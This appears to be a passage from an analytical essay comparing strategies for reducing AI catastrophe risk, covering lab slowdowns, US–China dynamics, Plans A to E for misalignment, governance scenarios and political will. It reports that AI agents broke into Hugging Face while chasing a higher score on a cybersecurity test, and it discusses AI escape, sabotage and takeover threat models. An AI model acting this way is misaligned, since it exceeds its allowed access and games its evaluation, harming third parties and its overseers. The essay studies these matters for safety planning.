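Anthropic also reassigned staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were moving. The company trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for part of the delay.

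Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research, which in this model mostly determines when dangerous capabilities arrive.

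Amodei's other measure, a waiting period, does better. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same kind of calculation for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

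| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period applies again to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than the period itself. The delay is still modest, because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so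 their rough agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

These figures don't include what Anthropic does with the time. More than a hundred extra people working on security for six weeks could reduce the risk of theft considerably, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. The estimate therefore undermines the case for delaying to buy time, but not the case for delaying so that staff can move to security work.

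A company that slows down alone also has the problem that its rivals continue. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its closest rival in 14. If only the leader delays by six months, the capability arrives in month 14, so the world gains two months. If only the rival delays, the world gains nothing. If both delay, it gains six months. The interaction formula works for months as well as for chances, and here it gives 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = +4 months. One company's slowdown thus strongly complements another's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

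Companies might escape the dilemma by promising to slow down if the others do, but each would need a way to check that the others had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because its securities filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing may satisfy an investor, but it gives a rival little reason to slow down too, so Adler asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

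### Nine strategic visions and the objectives they share

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues set out nine strategic visions to find out which policies work well with many theories at once. BlueDot Impact's course page *Visions of Victory*, which assigns the report as reading, describes the visions as a map with two axes, one from private to government control and the other from centralised to distributed development. An AI leviathan would be at the centralised end of the second axis, and defensive acceleration closer to the distributed end.

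The researchers rate each vision separately on the risks of takeover, war and concentrated power, and on feasibility. They describe these ratings as subjective. Red means high risk or low feasibility, green means low risk or high feasibility, and yellow means anything in between.

Separate ratings are useful here because whether two theories of change help or undermine each other can depend on which outcomes count as good. Putting all frontier development into one government project might make it easier to go slowly, which would complement technical research on preventing AI takeover. But it would also give a few officials control of the most powerful AI, so someone mainly worried about concentrated power could reasonably think the project conflicts with their own work.

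Delaney and colleagues find that some policy objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, are desirable under almost all of the visions. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and isn't bound by the developer's agreements, which is bad for both a moratorium and a careful national project. The value of other objectives depends on the vision. For example, enlarging America's lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. The researchers trace such differences to cruxes, including how fast AI progresses and how much it changes relations between countries.

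Convergence Analysis similarly recommends that people who can't choose between theories of victory prefer interventions that support several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. These would tend to leave people with more options later, even though nobody yet knows which ones. If there are few such interventions, it may be better to commit fully to one theory or to a small group of compatible ones.

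However, widely shared objectives can have side effects that not everyone wants. Better security at American companies makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up by stealing weights and research secrets, so it tends to widen the American lead. That lead matters less, or may even be unwelcome, if the goal is a balance of power. Nearly everyone should probably still favor better security, because theft spreads dangerous systems to anyone capable of stealing them.

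### The American lead and the balance of power

In his September essay, Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this as an unresolved tension and analyses it with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The model has four parameters: the gap in capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these, both players may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

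The article places Amodei's essay in the Subversion case, because Amodei assumes that China won't stop and relies on export controls to keep it behind. In the model, cutting the supply of chips to the player who is behind does not end Subversion, but it ends when that player comes to see a catastrophe as worse than before. The essay has three paragraphs on chips, by the article's count, and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

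The official reactions fit this worry. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's call as an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will see any proposal to slow down as a trick by whoever is ahead. The Global Times might have written the same about a proposal without export controls, so its reaction is only weak evidence that the controls hurt the proposal.

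The opposing view is that a lead makes it possible to slow down without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones closely, for example by training their models on the outputs of American models, known as distillation. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese competitors, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also calculates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

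If these figures are right, an American slowdown would partly slow China too. If American companies waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese companies would start learning from it about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. According to the article, delaying releases isn't really slowing down, because capabilities continue to grow inside the companies. That matters a great deal to anyone who worries mainly about loss of control, since an AI system can escape or sabotage research before its public release.

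This disagreement is partly about how long a slowdown needs to be. A lead of about a year can allow several months of caution, in which case widening the lead and slowing down complement each other. But no realistic lead is long enough for the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. The United States would need an agreement with China, and efforts to widen the lead could make China less willing to sign. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume development and try to slow China down only if negotiations failed, and even then it would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. *Plan A* put the international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* now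 suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

An agreement would also have to limit something the other side can observe. The New Indian Express points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they, unlike atmospheric tests, could not be detected from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

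### Public campaigns and access inside companies

Some people try to make AI companies safer from the inside, while others campaign to put public pressure on them. These efforts could easily conflict. Company leaders may stop listening to safety researchers whose friends denounce the companies on television, and the public may distrust campaigners who seem close to the companies.

People in the field took this possibility seriously. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls internal debates about whether to engage with Senator Bernie Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and whether building a mass movement would be destructive. The more technocratic people hesitated. Much of the left distrusted AI safety advocates, seeing them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies.

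Insiders who speak in public also face doubts about their motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere, but also reported an opposite charge from the commentator Liron Shapira, who called Anthropic arguably the worst offender at "tractability washing". Shapira argued that if a company full of worried people builds AI anyway, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it. Rob Miles, debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

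In 2026, however, campaigning and access mostly seemed to help each other. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter gave outside campaigners evidence, which they could hardly have produced themselves, that people building these systems were frightened too.

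Campaigners who want lab employees to sign a letter have to accept a weaker text. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes much of the employees' letter's success to what it avoids. It asks for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, uses "pace" where others use "pause", and doesn't spell out the full extent of the existential threats.

Access to the companies also grew while public pressure was strong. By September, a series of hacks by AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made AI safety a mainstream concern. Amodei then promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, soon did the same. If campaigning made companies less willing to give outsiders access, one would expect the opposite. But the hacks may have caused both the pressure and the promises, so this doesn't show that campaigning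 increased access. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also finds that the evaluators' access falls short of the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

### Safety techniques and the willingness to slow down

A technique that makes AI systems safer can also make people less willing to slow down, because the danger seems smaller. Amodei comes close to saying this in his second essay. As quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives as one reason his belief that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

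His proposed rules would forbid a company to train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match, so a company with better techniques would have to slow down less. Similarly, Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think the right preparation might make it possible to manage the risks of automated AI research while capabilities progress faster than they do today and bring new cures and other benefits.

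Replacing caution with safety is fine if the safety is real and measurable, but the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can measure it. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. The group prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which don't require anyone to judge how safe a model is. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if it can't.

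New safety techniques can do net harm if they reassure people much more than they protect them, because reassured people are less likely to slow down. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% with a slowdown and 30% without one, and the chance of a slowdown is 50%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 55%. If new techniques raise the first two figures to 90% and 40% but reduce the chance of a slowdown to *s*, the overall chance becomes 0.4 + 0.5*s*, so they do net harm only if *s* is below 0.3. If they raise those two figures by only two points each, they do net harm if *s* is below 0.46.

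Safety failures can have the opposite effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman, until then a leading advocate of going faster, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training. Better containment would have prevented the breach, and perhaps his change of mind too. This suggests that researchers who prevent small accidents should also publicise near misses. It doesn't justify weaker containment, since the next breach might do far more damage.

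Other technical work makes people more able or willing to slow down. Tests, for example, can show that a system is dangerous before it hurts anyone. The employees' letter says that the world lacks the technical tools to pace progress deliberately, so somebody has to invent them. Work on verification complements political will, much as alignment research complements time. Technical safety research is therefore too varied to have a single relation to slowing down.

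### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025 these questions led to an open dispute about whether people in AI safety are on the same side. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of capitalism or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want to race, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

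Tegmark observed that members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The camps split over a 2025 statement that opposed building superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the American frontier companies, and none signed. He said Camp A also tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

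Many replies debated whether it helps to talk of sides. One commenter thought the distinction was real but worried that the title would push people into factions and leave less room for nuanced views. Another answered that the old alliance had been confused from the start, because it grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who want to build it. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that Camp B's plans ignore how politics works, and would have taken them more seriously if they had resembled existing agreements such as the New START treaty on nuclear weapons. A commenter from OpenAI expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, with terrible results for safety. If so, a ban would conflict with the transparency on which other theories depend.

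*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from the same month, replaces the division into two camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The essay argues that the plans are not opposed. Somebody working on Plan 2 can agree that Plan 1 would be safer but think it unrealistic, and those working on Plan 1 can be glad that others are preparing in case it fails.

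In the formula's terms, this makes the plans look like two routes, and so like substitutes, though it can still make sense to fund both. The essay adds that Plan 2 gets so much more money that extra funding for Plan 1 seems more valuable even to people who have more hope for Plan 2. This can be true, depending on the numbers. Suppose a donor thinks Plan 2 has a 50% chance of working and Plan 1 has a 5% chance, independently. Raising Plan 1's chance by one percentage point raises the overall chance by half a point, since half the time Plan 2 would have worked anyway. Raising Plan 2's chance by one point raises the overall chance by 0.95 points. A donation to Plan 1 is therefore the better choice only if it raises that plan's chance nearly twice as much as it would raise Plan 2's. This is quite plausible for a neglected plan, because the first few donations probably accomplish the most. If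 the donor thought Plan 2 had only a 10% chance, the donation would have to raise Plan 1's chance only slightly more than it would raise Plan 2's.

Plan 1 depends partly on Plan 2's work, though, because it ends with people building an aligned superintelligence and so needs alignment research too. Several commenters also thought Plan 2 hurts Plan 1. One argued that people who aren't trying to stop the race, and who trust their own side's alignment work, will want to race faster. Another, in the discussion of Tegmark's essay, said the whole dispute is about whether alignment research is worth doing even though it may make racing look respectable.

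*Plan 1 and Plan 2* asked anyone who thought a successful Plan 1 would do harm to explain why, and a commenter listed reasons that others give. A long pause might become unstable, and the institutions that enforce it might stifle innovation of every kind. Leaders might also refuse to pause until they see a frightening demonstration, which someone would have to build first. This last reason is about when to pause, so a supporter of Plan 1 could accept it and still prepare the treaty now.

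The plans conflict most clearly where Plan 2 involves building the most capable systems. Anthropic calls its approach a "race to the top", by which it means showing that responsible practices are workable and getting competitors to copy them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice had attracted them, and says those companies often became more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but argues that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and inducing others to do the same. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic could do less damage to Plan 1 from second place and keep most of what its strategy contributes to Plan 2, but it would lose any influence that comes only from being first.

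## Which theory to back when the conditions are unknown

Every choice between theories of change depends on forecasts, mainly about when very capable AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how much political will there is. For example, someone who prepares for an AI race because they don't expect anyone to stop it is making a forecast about politics, and if they're wrong, they may spend years on the second-best plan. People have to choose before they know whether their forecasts are right, and the theory that fits the most likely conditions isn't always the best one to back.

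### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much political will they require. Less political will means less time for safety work before a competitor catches up.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while capabilities grow slowly and under control |
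| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company | Very little, with limited computing power | Get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to raise political will |

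In a handoff, people let AI systems run further AI development, including making successor systems safe. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed version of the first plan. According to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, today's world is roughly Plan D, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. *Ten people on the inside* describes the opposite extreme, a regime so cautious that the risk would be minimal if every developer followed it, but its author doubts that competition will allow this.

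Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because 7% would require a near-ideal version of the plan. These estimates are one forecaster's judgements, and the one for Plan A can't be very precise if it nearly tripled within a year.

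Another estimate is hard to reconcile with them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a company under Plan C, assuming the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and its management would slow down for several months if necessary. According to the roadmap, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even then. This sounds worse than 45% under Plan D, unless it only means that takeover is more likely than any other single outcome.

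### Weighting each plan by its chance

The overall risk is an average over the plans:

R = p_A × R_A + p_B × R_B + … + p_E × R_E,

where each *p* is the chance that the world ends up with that plan's conditions, and each *R* is the risk under them. If a project helps under only one plan, its value is the chance of that plan's conditions times the risk it removes there. If it helps under several, the values add up.

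In the following table, five projects cost the same and each helps under one plan. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Chance that its conditions hold | Risk the project removes there | Reduction in overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 2 points | 0.10 points |
| B | 15% | 1 point | 0.15 points |
| C | 20% | 1.5 points | 0.30 points |
| D | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.20 points |
| E | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |

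Plan D is twice as likely as Plan C, but the project for Plan C is the better choice because a company with a few months to spare can use more of what the researchers find. The project for Plan A could be the best choice, despite that plan's 5% chance, if it removed more than 6 percentage points of risk. That is nearly all the risk under Plan A by Greenblatt's first estimate, and about a third of it by his later one.

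Preparing for a world that is already fairly safe can therefore reduce overall risk only by a limited amount. With a 5% chance of Plan A and a 7% risk under it, removing all of that risk lowers the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points. With a 40% chance of Plan D and a 45% risk under it, the limit is 18 points. Plan E has the highest risk, but hardly anyone under it would use a safety technique even if they had one.

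A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* instead wants most effort to go into preparing for unlikely worlds where political will appears suddenly. The reader puts the chance of extinction or lost control at 98% if the research community continues roughly as it has. If this is right, safety work inside companies removes almost no risk, so it has little expected value even if Plan D is likely. Greenblatt and this reader could agree on how likely each plan is and still disagree about where to work, because they disagree about how much the work achieves.

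A project that helps under several plans can reduce overall risk more than any specialised project. In the example, a project that reduces risk by only half a point under each of Plans A to D lowers the overall risk by 0.40 points.

### Moving the world to a better plan

So far we have treated the chances of the plans as fixed, but people can also try to change them. If a campaign moves a probability *s* from Plan D to Plan A, it lowers the overall risk by *s* × (R_D − R_A). Moving one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.38 percentage points with Greenblatt's first estimates and 0.26 with the revised one, about as much as the best project in the table.

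His revision therefore makes reaching Plan A less valuable but preparing for it more valuable, since more risk remains to be removed under Plan A.

The smaller steps also matter a lot. Moving one percentage point from Plan E to Plan D is worth 0.30 points on Greenblatt's numbers, and persuading a careless company to support a small safety team is surely easier than arranging a treaty between the United States and China.

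The head of CeSIA complains that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed instead of as something to work on. This is only partly fair, because Greenblatt recommends raising political will under Plan E. The roadmap for Plan C also has the leading company use AI labour to make Plans A and B more likely, for instance by developing better ways to verify an international agreement or by demonstrating risks to governments. Work inside companies can therefore also help raise political will.

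The gap between R_D and R_A may misstate the value of a campaign. Governments might adopt Plan A because frightening evidence had shown them that alignment is very hard. The risk under Plan A would then look high partly because of that difficulty, and a campaign that persuaded governments without such evidence would be worth more than the gap. Governments might also sign up without really believing in the danger and then enforce the agreement badly, in which case the campaign would be worth less.

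### Timelines, alignment and cruxes

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares how strategies fare depending on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is. It considers cooperative development, a global moratorium, and strategic advantage, in which one side tries to get and keep a decisive lead.

| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | General assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
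| Cooperative development | Longer timelines and easier alignment | Most flexible, with the least risk of its own |
| Strategic advantage | Shorter timelines or moderately hard alignment, especially if cooperation looks unlikely | The most risk of its own |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment or extremely short timelines | Hardest to bring about |

The extremely short timelines in the last row are awkward, because they also leave the least time to negotiate a moratorium.

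One reader objected that cooperative development is the better choice only if alignment is almost certainly easy, because misalignment costs so much more than an unnecessary moratorium. Whether this is right depends on the sizes of the two mistakes. Suppose the chances of a good outcome are as follows:

| Strategy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative development | 90% | 20% |
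| Moratorium | 70% | 60% |

Choosing the moratorium loses 20 points if alignment is easy, and choosing cooperative development loses 40 points if it is hard. Cooperative development is therefore better if the chance of easy alignment is above two thirds. If the moratorium would succeed 88% of the time when alignment is easy, choosing it in that case loses only 2 points, and the chance of easy alignment has to be above 95% for cooperative development to be better. The reader takes this position, but makes an exception for people who think a moratorium might permanently prevent the development of friendly AI, since the loss from wrongly choosing the moratorium could then be very large.

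In this example the difficulty of alignment is a crux. It would not be one for somebody who expected the moratorium to do better in both columns, even though the answer would still greatly affect how things turn out. People can find their cruxes by going through their uncertainties one at a time and asking whether any plausible answer would change which strategy they prefer.

Alignment may also be of intermediate difficulty. *Different senses of alignment by default* describes the view that AI systems won't be aligned without special effort, but that a feasible effort would be enough. This view favours funding technical research, regulating the most advanced developers and making companies liable for more of the harm they cause. Someone who holds it has little reason to choose between the columns above, and should ask which strategy makes that effort most likely.

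How long a pause should last also depends on whether people could make good use of the extra time. The AI Futures Project also sketches a Plan S, which has a longer delay than Plan A, and one of the scenario's authors thinks it might be better. One reader wanted to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence. The author replied that substantially raising the whole world's intelligence would be very unlikely even in 60 years.

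### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a firmer conclusion in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The paper describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and includes about 400 research questions.

In their preferred scenario, countries first build an Off Switch, which consists of the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI development on demand. At some point they use it to impose a Halt, which might last for decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, AI development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate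 the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Bad lock-in means harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher conclude that every scenario except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

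Their conclusion depends less on conditions than the three-strategy analysis does, largely because they take a position on the main crux. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. For the National Project to work, the United States would have to keep its lead, avoid war, prevent power grabs at home, turn its AI into a decisive advantage and avoid building a misaligned system. They think several of these look very difficult.

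The ratings measure how dangerous each scenario would be, not how likely anyone is to bring it about, so the table has values for *R* in the earlier calculation but none for *p*, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of the Off Switch and Halt. A person could accept all sixteen ratings and still work on security at private companies, because the world is closest to Light-Touch. Many of Barnett and Scher's own research questions are about making the other scenarios less dangerous or moving from them to an Off Switch.

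The conditions a scenario depends on can easily change, as Threat of Sabotage shows. It requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing AI systems, but poor enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's progress. Better security at AI companies, which helps almost every other theory, could therefore make this one unstable. So could new technology that let developers train frontier models without thousands of advanced chips, because governments would find those projects harder to detect.

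### Testing policies against several futures

Scenario planning lets people compare policies before they agree on probabilities. Planners choose factors that are influential and very uncertain, combine them into a few contrasting futures, and check how each policy would do in each future. They describe the world first and add the plan afterwards, unlike the AI Futures Project, whose method is to write a plan out as a story.

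*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six such factors into five scenarios. The office left out any intervention by the British government so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, starts from two questions: whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates AI development or several compete. It also has five scenarios, each with two possible endings, so a reader can see how later choices affect the outcome.

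A few scenarios can't cover every possible future, since six factors with only two values each already give 64 combinations. GO-Science accepts that the real future will mix elements from several of its scenarios. A policy that works in four out of five scenarios also doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of working, because the fifth may be more likely than the other four together. Scenario planning is good at exposing policies that work only in the future policymakers expected, but if a policy does well in some futures and badly in others, people still need probabilities to decide.

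### Committing or keeping options open

People can sometimes put off the choice. In the earlier example of cooperative development and a moratorium, with a 70% chance that alignment is easy, committing to cooperative development gives a 69% chance of a good outcome and committing to the moratorium gives 67%. Someone who could find out how hard alignment is before choosing would have an 81% chance, 12 percentage points more than committing to cooperative development gives.

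In practice the test results will be less clear. If tests are right about the difficulty of alignment only 80% of the time, following them gives a chance of about 76%. If keeping both strategies available also lowers the chance by 5 points whatever happens, it drops to about 71%, barely better than committing to cooperative development straight away. Keeping both available is worthwhile if doing so lowers the chance only slightly and the evidence arrives while people can still act on it.

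Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think governments can afford to keep their options open on an enormous scale. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some oversight, and that the institutions for this take years to build. LawAI, the institute where both work, describes the core of the proposal as aggressively adopting policies that increase safety without significantly hindering innovation.

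The policies include reports to the government on the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, and rules that agencies can update. Winter and Bullock illustrate the last policy with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning system. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.

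Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical in how much it would spend. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth its cost, because a small improvement in how such a transition goes is worth so much. But the same reasoning seems to justify delaying AI companies a little, which they want to avoid. They reply that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, that authoritarian states would continue if democracies held back, and that powerful AI might prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic. Whether this is convincing depends largely on the risk of losing control of AI, since an uncontrolled system is unlikely to prevent such catastrophes.

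A reader of AI Frontiers, a newsletter that published Bullock's summary of the proposal, raised the separate problem of deciding when to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock partly answer this by suggesting rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs. Somebody still has to choose the trigger in advance and judge whether it has occurred, probably under pressure from companies that don't want the rules to take effect.

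Future of Life Institute's *How to govern AI when you can't predict the future*, an interview with Bullock, also covers the worry that the proposal is convenient for the AI industry. The proposed policies are designed to burden companies very little. Winter and Bullock say the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Such rules are relatively easy to pass, but they don't slow anything down until a government acts on what it learns.

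Meanwhile, some options may disappear. Barnett and Scher expect that without intervention, developers will openly release highly capable models, and no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Their Off Switch would also keep options open, because it would let governments halt AI development later without committing to a halt now. It would require monitoring specialised chips, which takes much more work than sending an occasional email. Winter and Bullock think an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. People who think a halt will likely be necessary should put the extra work into the Off Switch now, while those who don't can reasonably stop at the occasional email.

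### How much political will there is

Public concern about AI has grown, but AI still ranks low among people's priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites YouGov polls in which the share of people expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, when 43% were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Yet AI did not appear among the 24 national problems in a February 2025 Pew survey, and only about 1% of people named it when Gallup asked for the most important problem. Politicians have little reason to accept large sacrifices over a concern that people express only when asked about AI.

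By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The post says the number doubled roughly every 5.5 months, but growth from five members to 40 is only three doublings in about 40 months, or one every 13 months or so. Growth may have been faster recently. By the post's count, only about three members had gone much further than talking. It names Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, who introduced bills.

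International bodies seem to be at an earlier stage. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, about 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, and only about ten discussed extinction or something comparable. Many more, over 200, called for "red lines". The most recent G7 declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

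The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and admits to a stake in the argument. The post also gives reasons to doubt that advocacy works quickly. In one study of political persuasion, ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. But one campaigner in Canada brought together a cross-party group of MPs and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would like at least as many advocates as researchers. Because there are so few advocates, an extra one could well achieve more than an extra researcher, though the doorstep study suggests that neither should expect fast results.

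The employees' letter and Amodei's call for a compulsory waiting period, both from later in 2026, suggest that companies have moved some way from Plan D towards Plan C. But after the hostile reactions from President Trump and Chinese state media, Plan A still lacks the support of the US and Chinese governments, which it needs most.

Political will could also rise suddenly after an accident. The head of CeSIA doubts that people can count on this, because an alarming event changes people's minds only if they already know what it would mean. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, got the attention of officials the author met, but most worried only about cyberattacks and some asked whether it was just hype. The July break-in at Hugging Face did more to change Sam Altman's mind. He ran the company whose agents had caused it and knew the technology well, whereas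 most ministers would need someone to explain why such a break-in matters.

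## Spreading effort across theories, and the problem of shared failure

Even if everyone working on AI safety agreed on which theory of change was most likely to succeed, they shouldn't all work on it. The first few people to take up a problem can try the most promising ideas, leaving less promising ones for those who join later. Because of these diminishing returns, an extra person will at some point achieve more on the second-best theory, even though it is less likely to work.

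Most investors, by contrast, spread their money because they dislike large losses. Someone with a few thousand dollars can buy more of a share without noticeably lowering its return, so an investor who cared only about expected gain would put everything into the share with the highest expected return. Splitting money equally between two independent, equally volatile shares with the same expected return leaves the expected gain unchanged but reduces the typical swing (the standard deviation) by about 29%. A community with diminishing returns should spread its effort even if it doesn't mind risk, because it can expect to achieve more that way.

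### How far to spread

Let V₁(x₁) be the value of putting an amount of effort x₁ into the first approach, and so on for the others. If the approaches don't affect one another as complements or substitutes, the community wants the largest total V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) that its budget allows. With diminishing returns, it gets this when

V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = … = Vₙ′(xₙ)

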